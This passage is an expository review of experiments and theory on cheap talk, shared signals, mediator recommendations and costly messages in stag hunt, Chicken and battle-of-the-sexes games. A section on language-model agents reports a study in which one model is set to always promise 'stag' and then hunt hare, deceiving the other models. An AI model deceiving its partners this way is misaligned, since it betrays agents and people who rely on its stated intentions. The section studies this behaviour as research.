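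Talk can also leave players worse off by leading them to an equilibrium. In a version of the game Chicken, two players get 2.5 each if both give way and nothing if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. Both giving way is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by insisting. Without talk, players at levels 1 and 3 give way and those at level 2 insist. If 20% of players are at level 2 and the rest are at levels 1 and 3, they average 2.24. With one speaker, the players always reach an equilibrium, where they average 2. Ellingsen and Östling show that talk lowers the average whenever fewer than a third of players are at level 2.

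Players can also use talk to deceive. In another of their games, the first player always does better with W than with X, and the second player does better with Y against W and with Z against X. Without talk, they play W and Y and get 3 and 2. A level-2 speaker in the first role says "I will choose X" to get the second player to choose Z, then chooses W. If this works, the speaker gets 4 and the listener gets nothing. Level-3 listeners recognize the deception, but level-1 and level-2 listeners do not.

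Crawford also applied level-k reasoning to the battle of the sexes. *Let's talk it over* (Crawford, 2017) replaces the equilibrium assumptions in Farrell's and Rabin's analyses with a level-k model, and partly supports their assumptions about how players use language.

### A slight preference for honesty

Ellingsen and Östling assume that players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. Without this assumption, talk would not affect behavior in their model. The assumption comes from Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull, who showed in 2008 that it leads to efficient equilibria in an evolutionary model, whether one player speaks or both do.

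Such a weak preference can matter, for example in a population where everyone hunts rabbits and ignores messages. Since lying gains them nothing, they all honestly say "rabbits". Newcomers can then say "stag" and hunt stag only with partners who say it too. They get 9 with each other and still get 7 with everyone else, so their strategy can spread. Without the preference for honesty, the rabbit hunters might also say "stag", and the newcomers could not recognize each other.

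A preference for honesty that only breaks ties would not stop Aumann's rabbit hunter from lying, however, because he expects to gain by it. Suppose instead that lying lowers the speaker's payoff by c, perhaps through guilt. Saying "stag" and hunting rabbits then yields 7 + r − c in the earlier calculation. This beats admitting to rabbits if r is above c, and beats hunting stag if r is below (7 − c)/8. When c is small, lying is still the best plan for most values of r, but once c reaches 7/9, it is not the best plan for any. A hunter who says "stag" then has no reason to hunt rabbits, so the partner can believe him.

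In Aumann's stag hunt, a hunter who lies gains at most 1, while a partner who believes the lie gets 0 instead of 7. *Promises and Conventions* develops a theory of agreements before play in which people weigh the liar's gain against the partner's loss. On that view, many people would hesitate to lie in this game.

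## Experiments on talking before play

Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag should change nothing, while Farrell and Rabin expected it to help a lot. Experimenters have tested this by letting some players send short messages before a stag hunt and keeping others silent. In most of these experiments, partners changed every round so players could not build up trust in one person. The options had neutral names such as A and B, but the descriptions below call them stag and rabbits.

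### Messages from both players

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used a stag hunt in which both players get 1,000 if they hunt stag together. Hunting rabbits always pays 800, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players hunted stag in 0% of cases with no messages, 53% with a message from one player, and 90% with simultaneous messages from both.

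Aumann's argument does not apply to this game, because a rabbit hunter gains nothing by lying. Clark and colleagues therefore compared it with a second game, in which a rabbit hunter does better if the partner hunts stag. For each game, 40 people played ten rounds without communicating, and another 40 played ten rounds in which both players in a pair first announced on a computer what they intended to choose.

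| | Game I | Game II |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff if both hunt stag | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each player's payoff if both hunt rabbits | 800 | 700 |
| Payoff of a lone rabbit hunter | 800 | 900 |
| Payoff of a lone stag hunter | 0 | 0 |
| Both hunted stag, silent | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both hunted stag, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Miscoordination, silent | 30% | 27% |
| Miscoordination, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |

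In each game, more than 80% of the messages were promises to hunt stag, but the games differed in how often players kept them. When both players had said "stag", both hunted it in 137 of 148 cases in Game I, but in only 32 of 130 in Game II. After these agreements in Game II, the partner hunted stag about half the time. Hunting stag is the better choice only if that probability is above 87.5%, so the players who distrusted the agreement were right.

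The frequencies imply that messages even lowered the average payoff slightly in Game II, from 649 points to 638, because so many more players ended up hunting stag alone. In Game I, messages raised the average from 684 to 886.

These results support Aumann, although the motive to lie is not the only difference between the games. Hunting stag is also slightly riskier in Game II than in Game I, where it requires only 80% confidence that the other player will do the same. The difference in risk probably mattered less, because the silent groups behaved much the same in both games.

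Players often failed to reach the better equilibrium even when they had no motive to lie. In a third game, both players earned 1,000 if they hunted stag together. Hunting rabbits paid 900 if the partner did the same and only 700 if the partner hunted stag, so a rabbit hunter wanted the partner to know the truth. Players kept most of their agreements, but only about half the messages promised stag, and both players hunted it in only about 19% of cases. Many used talk to secure the 900 because, given the frequencies in the experiment, a player who said "rabbits" and then made the best choice could expect about 880 points, compared with 856 for a player who said "stag".

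### Messages from one player

Charness got very different results in Barcelona with three stag hunts of Aumann's type. In all of them, hunting stag together paid 90 each, hunting rabbits together paid 70 each, and a lone rabbit hunter received 80. The third game is the running example with every payoff multiplied by ten. One randomly chosen member of each pair marked an intended choice on paper, the other read it, and both then chose.

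| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a lone stag hunter | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Confidence needed to hunt stag | 67% | 86% | 87.5% |
| Both hunted stag, silent | 21% | 13% | 17% |
| Both hunted stag, with a message | 84% | 88% | 86% |

Players promised to hunt stag in about 95% of the messages, and both players then hunted it in 282 of 315 cases. In the silent groups, joint stag hunts became rarer with experience and settled at about 10%. Silent players of Game 3 averaged 66.75 points, less than the 70 they would have got if everyone had hunted rabbits. With messages, players averaged 83.78.

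Listeners in Game 3 gained only slightly by trusting the message. Speakers who promised to hunt stag did so in 79 of 89 cases (88.8%), barely above the 87.5% needed for stag to pay as well on average as rabbits. Hunting stag therefore earned a listener about one point more on average than hunting rabbits would have.

To test whether people simply felt bound by what they had written, Charness ran the same procedure with a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 90 each and mutual betrayal paid 70 each. If only one player cooperated, that player got 10 and the other got 120. Speakers promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases but kept the promise in only seven. Listeners hardly ever cooperated either. Unlike a promise to hunt stag, a promise to cooperate is not self-committing, so it had little effect even in writing.

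Another treatment tested Farrell's suggestion that the order of message and action matters. Speakers in Game 2 now recorded their choice before writing the message, and listeners knew this. Joint stag hunts fell from 88% to 38%. Of the 95 speakers who had chosen rabbits, 63 said "stag", as Aumann's argument predicts. The rest told the truth, so the message carried a little information. For a listener, hearing "stag" raised the probability that the speaker had chosen stag from 47% to 57%, still far below the required 86%.

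Groups differed widely around this average. Charness divided the players into six groups of six and changed partners only within each group. Two groups came to hunt stag almost all the time, two settled on rabbits, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. In one group everyone who sent or received a "stag" message hunted stag, while in another hardly anyone did. This is consistent with Farrell's view that both trust and distrust are self-fulfilling. With only six groups, however, Charness could not reliably tell whether play in this treatment differed from play without messages.

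### Why one speaker sometimes does better than two

In the battle of the sexes, a single speaker has an obvious advantage. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared silence with one-way messages, one round of two-way messages and three rounds. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, gives the results:

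| Messages | Players coordinated |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| One-way | 95% |
| Two-way, one round | 55% |
| Two-way, three rounds | 63% |

Players almost always went to the speaker's favorite event when only one of them could speak. When both could speak, each could sincerely announce a different event, which left them no closer to agreeing. Further rounds of talk helped modestly, about as much as Farrell's theory predicts.

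Crawford explains that the players here have to break the symmetry between them, which is easier if only one speaks. In the stag hunt, the players already agree on the best outcome, and talk reassures them. A lone speaker reassures the listener but gets no reassurance in return, so two-way talk should work better. This fits Cooper and colleagues' 1992 stag hunt experiment, where two-way messages led to the better equilibrium far more often than one-way messages did.

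Later evidence does not fit this. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) tested all three arrangements in the same stag hunt with 136 people recruited online. Players earned 9 each at the better equilibrium and 7 each at the safer one. In the last five of 15 rounds, both players hunted stag in 20% of cases without messages, 90% with one-way messages and 51% with two-way messages.

Two-way talk could fail because a player didn't say "stag", or because both players said it but one or both didn't act on it. In the table, the second percentage covers only the cases where everyone who spoke said "stag".

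| Experiment | Speakers | All speakers said "stag" | Both then hunted stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, three stag hunts | 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Charness, with Clark and colleagues' Game I payoffs | 1 | 83% | 86% |
| Charness, with Clark and colleagues' Game II payoffs | 1 | 100% | 84% |
| Agranov, equal payoffs | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| Clark and colleagues, Game I | 2 | 74% | 93% |
| Clark and colleagues, Game II | 2 | 65% | 25% |
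| Agranov, equal payoffs | 2 | 62% | 82% |

When both players send messages, either one may fail to propose stag. If each proposes it with probability 0.92, independently of the other, both do so only 85% of the time. In Agranov's experiment, both did so only 62% of the time, so people must also have been more hesitant to propose stag when their partner was sending a message too. Since players generally hunted stag only if both had proposed it, one cautious message was usually enough to keep them from hunting it together.

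Two-way talk can still do better than one-way talk if nearly everyone learns to say "stag". Clark and colleagues' players said it 66% of the time in the first round and 88% from the fourth round on. Cooper and colleagues' 90% comes from players who had already practiced for 11 rounds. When both players said "stag" in Game I, they hunted it more reliably than pairs with one speaker and the same payoffs, which is the reassurance that Crawford describes.

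The 100% in the table shows how a motive to lie can help players coordinate on stag. With the Game I payoffs, a speaker who plans to hunt rabbits loses nothing by saying so, and in Charness's sessions 20 of 120 speakers said "rabbits". With the Game II payoffs, a speaker gains by saying "stag" whatever he or she plans to do, and all 120 speakers said it. The listeners believed the message, most of the speakers expected them to, and both players hunted stag 84% of the time, although Aumann had concluded that such a message is worthless.

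With these same Game II payoffs, both players hunted stag in only 18.5% of cases in Manchester. The number of speakers probably accounts for part of the gap, but Charness also used paper messages instead of computers, and the students in Barcelona may have expected more trust from each other. Clark and colleagues found much the same behavior in sessions held in 1994 and 1996, so their result was probably not due to one unusually distrustful group.

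Ellingsen and Östling's level-k model fits only some of these results. If a fraction p of players reason just one step ahead and the rest reason further, the model predicts that both players hunt stag with probability 1 − p when one speaks and 1 − ¾p² when both do. Cooper and colleagues' 53% with one speaker corresponds to p = 0.47, for which the model predicts 83% with two, fairly close to the 90% they found. Agranov's 90% with one speaker corresponds to p = 0.1, for which the model predicts 99% with two, but the actual rate was 51%. For any p, the model predicts at least as high a rate with two speakers as with one, so something other than limited reasoning must have caused the drop in Agranov's experiment.

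### When the players do not gain equally

Agranov also tested a version in which only one player gained from the better equilibrium. The players' combined payoff at that equilibrium was still 18, but one of them got no more than the 7 available at the safer equilibrium. Both players chose the better equilibrium in 2% of cases without messages, 27% with one-way messages and 28% with two-way messages.

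With one speaker, both players followed the message at least 80% of the time, but fewer than half the messages proposed the better equilibrium, so distrust was not the main problem. The player who stood to gain proposed it even less often (38%) than the one who did not (48%). Agranov suggests that players cared about the inequality. Those who stood to gain may also have expected a refusal, since the other player had nothing to lose by staying with the safer option.

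Players who meet repeatedly can even out such inequalities over time. *Communication and Coordination in a Two-Stage Game* (2015) reports an experiment in which pairs could avoid a confrontation by choosing opposite options, but one player then got more than the other. Many pairs learned to take turns. Communication made pairs more likely to resolve the conflict, even when only one player could speak.

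Players may also differ in what they know. *Coordination in games with incomplete information* (McDaniel, 2011) studies two firms deciding whether to enter a market. One firm knows whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, while the other knows only that one of these has a probability of 70%. The informed firm can announce a plan. In the stag hunt, each firm gets 4 if both stay out and 2 if both enter, and a firm that stays out alone gets nothing.

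Staying out requires 67% confidence that the other firm will also stay out if a lone entrant gets 3, but only 40% if a lone entrant gets 1. McDaniel found that informed players benefited from talk only in the less risky version. The lower payoff also removes a stag hunt player's motive to lie, because a firm that plans to enter now prefers the other to enter too. The experiment therefore cannot show whether talk helped because of lower risk or greater credibility. Partners also stayed together for 16 rounds, so some players may have been protecting a reputation for honesty.

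### Larger groups and free conversation

One person's promise helps less in a large group, where anyone who stays silent may still spoil the result. In 2007, Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann added costless messages to the minimum-effort and median-effort games of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. They found that groups could then converge quickly on the best equilibrium, whereas silent groups had often got stuck at a worse one. According to Charness, Roberto Weber and colleagues found that groups playing the minimum-effort game coordinated more when a larger share of members spoke at the same time. This fits Ellingsen and Östling's argument that everyone needs to hear from everyone else.

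The messages so far only named an option, but in free conversation people can also explain their reasons, propose a rule or make a threat. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* describes two people who repeatedly chose blocks from a shared set. They worked out that taking turns with the better sets would be best, but one of them took the better set three times in a row. The other warned of retaliation and carried it out, which left both worse off. After that, they took turns until the end. They could not have proposed or enforced this arrangement with messages limited to "I intend to choose A".

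One person's message can also influence a whole group. In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) let one group member send a free-form text to the others before everyone decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Contributions rose substantially and varied less, even though the others could not reply with promises. People in such a game have an incentive to let others pay, so the message must have done more than reassure them. Agranov suggests that free-form messages might also help when players gain unequally from the better equilibrium, but did not test this.

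Talking can help players learn a game's payoffs. Hallers-Haalboom, de Jaegher and colleagues (2025), in *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game*, had 127 pairs of students play 40 rounds of an online stag hunt without telling them the payoffs. Joint stag hunts became more common over time only among pairs who could communicate. Those pairs could share both what they had learned about the payoffs and what they planned to do, so comparing them with silent pairs does not show how much each kind of information helped. Keeping the same partner was not enough to make silent pairs hunt stag together more often over time.

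### Messages between language models

Researchers have repeated some of these experiments with language models, though not with today's strongest ones. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different models play a stag hunt that paid each model 10 if all four hunted stag. A hare hunter always got 3, and a stag hunter got nothing if anyone chose hare. Cooperation was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each model could first broadcast one word, usually "stag".

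A hare hunter in this game has no motive to lie, so the result resembles Cooper and colleagues' two-way experiment more than a test of Aumann's argument. The instructions may also have contributed, because models in the messaging version were told to send a word that would help them coordinate, while models in the silent version got no such hint. Groups made up of two pairs of related models cooperated 52.2% of the time even in silence, and 100% with messages.

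El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, used the same game for five rounds and found that all four models hunted stag in 77% of rounds. They then made one player always say "stag" but hunt hare. The other models hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Some never went back to stag after being deceived, while others kept hunting it even though the group could no longer succeed. The models that tended to stop hunting stag permanently averaged 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for the more persistent ones.

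Cooperation also collapsed without a deceiver when El Mir and colleagues told the models that they could see only some of the messages. When each model saw only its two neighbors' messages, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the models, all four hunted stag in every round. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to knowing that messages were hidden. But the second version also left out the number of players, so a model may not have realized that anyone besides its neighbors was playing.

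Messages had a different effect in games with two players and smaller models. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters in repeated games. In its stag hunt, a player needs to be only 33% confident that its partner will hunt stag to do the same, so stag is also the less risky option. Without messages, many models kept switching between the options. When both players sent a one-sentence message before each round, switching in the stag hunt fell by 38.7 percentage points. Across all four games, players also more often reached the outcome that corresponds to a joint stag hunt. The messages seem to have steadied erratic players rather than persuaded wary ones to take a risk.

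Talk helped less in the battle of the sexes. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models exchange free-form messages in a version that paid 10 and 7. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never matching to matching fairly often. With messages, it improved only slightly and did worse overall. Llama 4 Maverick tended to earn more with messages in Vietnamese, but often slightly less in English and Arabic. Each setting had only ten runs and the results varied widely, so the differences between languages may not be reliable.

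The instructions given to a model can also change the effect of talk. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, told each player to be either cooperative or selfish, without telling its partner which. Across four games, including a stag hunt, messages tended to lower cooperation in pairs with a selfish player, though the size and direction of the effect depended on the model.

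## Shared signals, recommendations and visible preparations

When both people in the battle of the sexes can talk, they often name different events and get no closer to meeting. They can settle the matter by agreeing to go to the ballet if a coin lands heads and to the boxing match if it lands tails. After heads, each expects the other at the ballet and would get 0 by going to the boxing match alone, so even the player who prefers boxing does best to go to the ballet. They always meet, and each gets 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

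### Correlated equilibrium

The coin toss is a simple case of correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. As van Damme explains, an impartial mediator draws a combination of options at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

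Let σ(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to the first player and b to the second. The first player has no reason to disobey if

Σ σ(a, b)·u₁(a, b) ≥ Σ σ(a, b)·u₁(a′, b) for every a and every alternative a′,

where both sums are over the second player's options b. The second player's condition is similar. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two recommendations are independent, so that neither player's own recommendation carries any information about the other's.

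Private recommendations can achieve more than a coin in the game of Chicken. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it as a dispute between two countries over territory. Each would like to send in troops while the other holds back, but if both send troops, the likely result is war. These payoffs come from Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*:

| | Insist | Give way |
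|---|---|---|
| Insist | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| Give way | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

In each pure equilibrium, one player insists and the other gives way. In the mixed equilibrium, each player insists with probability 2/5 and has an expected payoff of 5.4. A coin toss between the pure equilibria gives each player 6 on average, and no way of randomizing among the three equilibria gives both players more.

A mediator can do better by choosing with equal probability among three outcomes: only the first player insists, only the second insists, or both give way. If both players obey, each expects (9 + 3 + 7)/3, or about 6.33. A player told to insist knows that the other has been told to give way, so insisting yields 9 and giving way only 7. A player told to give way thinks the other is equally likely to have been told to insist or to give way. Giving way then yields an average of (3 + 7)/2 = 5, and insisting yields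 (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5.

This works only because the recommendations are private. If the mediator publicly told both players to give way, each would insist in order to get 9 instead of 7. Even in private, the mediator can recommend that both give way at most 3/7 of the time, which yields the best equal payoff, 6 3/7. If the mediator recommended it more often, a player told to give way would think the other too likely to do the same, and would insist.

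### Agreeing on the signal

Players who share a signal must still choose among equilibria. The couple could instead go to the boxing match on heads and the ballet on tails. If one of them follows this rule and the other follows the reverse, they never meet. They could also ignore the coin and always go to the ballet, or always to the boxing match. The coin therefore turns two pure equilibria into four, and a six-sided die would turn them into 2⁶ = 64. They must also agree to watch the coin rather than, say, the weather. A mediator's recommendations have a more obvious meaning, but it is still an equilibrium for everyone to ignore them, as with talk.

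Aumann argued in 1987 that correlated equilibrium does not need a mediator. He proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge and they have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information, the probabilities of their choices form a correlated equilibrium. This is a stronger prediction than rationalizability makes. In the running stag hunt example, anyone who hunts stag must be at least 7/8 sure that the partner will too, so under a common prior, stag hunters would be alone at most one time in eight. In the silent sessions at Manchester, they were alone 71% of the time. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that a common prior is hard to justify, and the Manchester players evidently did not reason from one. Even with a common prior, the players could both hunt stag or both hunt rabbits.

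### Irrelevant public signals

Economists call a random signal that has no bearing on payoffs a sunspot, after William Jevons's nineteenth-century theory that solar activity affected the business cycle. In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) gave the first direct evidence that such signals can affect a market. Traders had to share an understanding of what the signal meant for it to have an effect. The signal always had an effect in a call market, where traders could not see each other's orders, but only occasionally in a double auction, where they could see bids and offers. Visible bids probably gave traders a better guide to each other's intentions than the signal did.

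Most early experiments first trained people to rely on the signal. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) left out this training in *The Power of Sunspots*. Two players each chose a number from 0 to 100 and lost money in proportion to the square of the distance between their choices. Any number was as good as any other if both chose it, but 50 was the safest choice for someone who had no idea what the other would do. When both players saw the same random signal, either 0 or 100, they reliably learned to choose that number.

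In equilibrium, players in this game should not follow private signals, even if the signals usually agree. Suppose each player privately sees either 0 or 100, and the two signals match 90% of the time. If the partner always chooses the number shown, a player who sees 100 expects the partner's choice to average 90, so 90 is the best reply. If the partner reasons the same way, the average falls to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82, and further steps bring it down toward 50. Yet some groups did follow highly correlated private signals. Adding private signals to a public one also weakened the public signal's influence, and some groups then failed to coordinate at all.

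According to Fehr and colleagues, sunspots have less influence when one equilibrium has other advantages. In one earlier experiment, players did not coordinate on the signal when another equilibrium paid everyone more and was also safe.

### Do people follow a mediator?

Cason and Sharma's *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007) tested private recommendations in a version of Chicken. Players got 39 each if both gave way and 3 each if both insisted. If only one insisted, that player got 48 and the other got 9. A quarter of the time, a mediator told both players to give way. The rest of the time, it told one of them, chosen at random, to insist and the other to give way. Players who both followed the recommendations would average 31.125 each, compared with 28.5 if they tossed a coin to decide who insisted.

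Players followed about 80% of the recommendations. Those told to give way had little reason to obey, because giving way and insisting both had an expected payoff of 21 even if the other player was certain to obey. If the other player obeyed only 80% of the time, insisting was slightly better, with an expected payoff of 22.8, compared with 22.2 for giving way.

Cason and Sharma then paired people with robots that always obeyed the recommendations. The people followed them too, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Concern about the other player's payoff therefore cannot explain the earlier disobedience. People had disobeyed because they were unsure what the other player would do.

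Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people would also follow recommendations that made them worse off, or ones that a selfish player should reject. They had 192 people play the Chicken game in the table above for 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, changing partners between rounds. Each person faced one of four sets of recommendations. "Expected by chance" is how often players would have done as recommended if they had ignored the mediator and played the mixed equilibrium.

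| Recommendations | Payoff if both always obey | Obeyed | Expected by chance | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: the three outcomes described above, equally likely | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% | 5.44 |
| Coin toss: one insists, the other gives way | 6.00 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 5.65 |
| Bad: as in the coin toss 80% of the time, both insist 20% | 4.80 | 54.1% | 48.3% | 5.18 |
| Very good: both give way 80% of the time, one insists 20% | 6.80 | 59.9% | 58.0% | 5.35 |

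The first three sets are correlated equilibria, but the "very good" set is not. There, a player told to give way expects to earn 8 by insisting and only about 6.6 by obeying. Players followed its recommendations little more often than chance would predict, so they were not simply trying to please the experimenters. They also mostly disregarded the bad recommendations, although these form a correlated equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only if they form a correlated equilibrium that also pays more than the available Nash equilibria.

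The observed rates of obedience suggest how trust in recommendations sustains itself. With the good recommendations, obeying was the better choice on average, even though others disobeyed about a quarter of the time. With the bad ones, a player told to insist faced an opponent who insisted about 40.5% of the time, just above the 40% at which insisting stops being the better choice. The gains were small. The average payoff was 5.39 without recommendations, and average payoffs did not differ statistically significantly between the four sets.

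### What giving something up can reveal

Players can also signal which equilibrium they have in mind by what they give up before the game. The other player's inference from this signal is called forward induction, which Elon Kohlberg proposed in 1981. Suppose that in the battle of the sexes, attending the same event gives 3 to the player who prefers it and 1 to the other. The first player prefers the ballet to the boxing match and can take a sure 2 instead of playing. Going to the boxing match would give the first player at most 1, so a first player who turns down the 2 must be planning to go to the ballet. If the second player works this out, both go there and the first gets 3.

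This reasoning eliminates another equilibrium, in which the first player takes the 2 for fear that the second would insist on boxing.

The same idea gets around Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt. Hunters can say "I will hunt stag" whatever they plan to do, but a hunter who turns down a guaranteed payoff of 8.5 to play the game must be planning to hunt stag, since hunting rabbits never yields more than 8.

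One objection is that the second player might take the refusal for a mistake, as Harsanyi and Selten's theory requires. Forward induction can also give surprisingly strong results. Suppose there is no sure payoff of 2, but the first player can publicly burn 1 before the game. Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel showed in 1992 that merely having this option is enough to secure the first player's favorite outcome:

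1. Burning 1 and going to the boxing match yields at most 0. Going there without burning anything yields at least 0, so a player who burns money must be planning to go to the ballet.
2. The second player therefore responds to burning by going to the ballet, which gives the first player 3 − 1 = 2.
3. A first player who burns nothing and goes to the boxing match gets at most 1. Since burning would have yielded 2, a player who burns nothing must also be planning to go to the ballet.
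4. Both go to the ballet, and the first player gets 3 without burning anything.

An unused chance to waste money seems unlikely to settle a real couple's argument. The result also depends on only one player having the option.

Experiments give forward induction mixed support. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) reviews several. In a battle of the sexes with a sure alternative, the alternative helped the player who held it, but players chose it far more often than forward induction predicts. Another experiment supported the theory only in simple games, where it amounts to ruling out dominated strategies. In a third, people followed the money-burning argument when the game unfolded in steps but not when they saw it as a single table. A simpler explanation for some apparent successes may be that people who have paid to play avoid choices that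 would lose them money and expect others to do the same.

### Messages that cost money

Blume, Kriss and Weber let both players pay to send a message before playing the stag hunt from Cooper and colleagues' 1992 experiment. In this game, hunting stag together earns each player 1,000 points, while hunting rabbits always earns 800. Each player could say "stag", say "rabbits" or stay silent. The experiment had 250 participants in groups of ten, and each played 40 rounds with randomly changing partners.

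Suppose a message costs 100 and both players expect to stay silent and hunt rabbits, for 800 each. If one of them unexpectedly pays to say "stag", that player must hope to get more than 800, which is possible only by hunting stag. The partner should therefore hunt stag too, and the speaker gets 900 after paying for the message. This makes silence followed by rabbits unstable. An equilibrium in which both pay to say "stag" and then hunt it, for 900 each, is also unstable. A player who unexpectedly stays silent must expect at least 900, which hunting rabbits cannot provide. The only pure equilibrium outcome that survives is for both to stay silent and hunt stag.

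This argument assumes that players judge each surprise against what they expected in equilibrium. Ruling out dominated strategies is not enough, because a player might have paid to speak in the hope that the partner would too, and might go back to hunting rabbits when the partner stays silent. But if both had expected silence, the partner's silence would not have changed the speaker's plan.

| Cost of a message | Players who said "stag" | Players who hunted stag |
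|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | – | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% |
| 10 points | 24% | 83% |
| 100 points | 11% | 76% |
| 300 points | 5% | 28% |

A price of 10 points per message, less than half a US cent, was enough to stop most players from sending one, but they still hunted stag nearly as often as players whose messages were free. When a message cost 300 points, players mostly hunted rabbits. Such a message was never worth sending, because the better equilibrium pays only 200 points more than the safe one. Simply seeing the word "stag" on the screen is therefore unlikely to have caused the higher rate of stag hunting in the other groups.

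When messages cost 10 or 100, about 80% of players hunted stag in the first round, so they did not need experience to reach this outcome. But they may not have gone through the whole argument. Perhaps they merely thought that anyone worried about their partner would have sent a message. The comparison with groups without messages is also less secure than the averages suggest, since one of those three groups came to hunt stag too. Blume and colleagues also cite experiments in which larger groups failed to make good use of costly messages.

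### Watching each other prepare

People often reveal their plans by preparing for them. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) builds this into a stag hunt. Each hunter first packs either stag gear or rabbit nets. Each then looks at the other's equipment from a distance and identifies it correctly with probability π. Finally, each decides whether to go ahead. If either refuses, perhaps by making a noise that scares off the animals, both start again and can pack something else. The delay multiplies all later payoffs by δ, a number slightly below 1.

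Seeing a partner's equipment is more informative than hearing a promise because neither hunter can change equipment without starting again. Even so, both packing rabbit nets remains an equilibrium if nobody makes mistakes, because a hunter who insisted on a partner with stag gear would never find one.

Occasional mistakes change this. With the payoffs of the running example, suppose the partner always goes ahead and usually packs nets, but packs stag gear by mistake 5% of the time. Suppose also that glances are 99.9% accurate and each delay reduces the payoff by 0.1%. A hunter who packs nets and goes ahead has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 8 = 7.05. A hunter who always packs stag gear can refuse to go ahead until the partner appears to have packed it too. This takes about 20 rounds on average, but the expected payoff is about 8.67.

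Kuhle also calculates how likely the partner must be to pack stag gear and be willing to go ahead for packing stag gear to be the only best choice. With the payoffs of the running example, it is enough for this probability to exceed

8(1 − δπ) / [π(9 − 8δ)].

This is about 15% if δ and π are both 0.99, and about 1.6% if both are 0.999. In the ordinary stag hunt, a hunter needs 87.5% confidence. As glances become more accurate and hunters lose less from delay, the probability that they end up hunting stag together approaches 1 in every equilibrium, even though hunting rabbits is risk-dominant. Threatening to punish a hunter who keeps refusing cannot prevent this, because the partner's mistakes still provide chances to hunt stag.

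In the large populations considered earlier, rare mistakes usually led to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Here they lead away from it, partly because the main theorem assumes that all mistakes are in favor of stag. Kuhle shows separately that the stag equilibrium withstands mistakes in favor of rabbits if they occur less than one time in nine in the running example. The accuracy of glances matters more. If glances were only 90% accurate in the example with 5% mistakes, about two-thirds of apparent sightings of stag gear would be false. Waiting for such a sighting would then be worth only about 2.9, much less than hunting rabbits.

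The result also requires that each hunter be able to call off the hunt. Suppose instead that either hunter can force it to start without a penalty. If one hunter has stag gear and a partner with nets forces the start, the stag hunter gets 0, however clearly he saw the nets. Screening is then useless, and all three equilibria of the ordinary stag hunt return, unless mistakes in favor of stag are very common. If the penalty for forcing the start is greater than 8, no hunter with nets would do it, because a rabbit hunter can't earn more than 8, and the stag outcome is selected again. If the penalty is small but positive, the rabbit equilibrium can survive.

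In earlier models, players reached good outcomes through commitment. In a procedure that Ehud Kalai studied in 1981, a player who switches to the cooperative option cannot immediately switch back, so the other can safely follow. Kuhle's hunters can always change their plans, so they rely on the right to refuse. A joint venture that needs both partners' signatures gives each partner this right. Depositors in a bank run don't have it, because although they may see each other lining up outside the bank, each can withdraw money without the others' consent.
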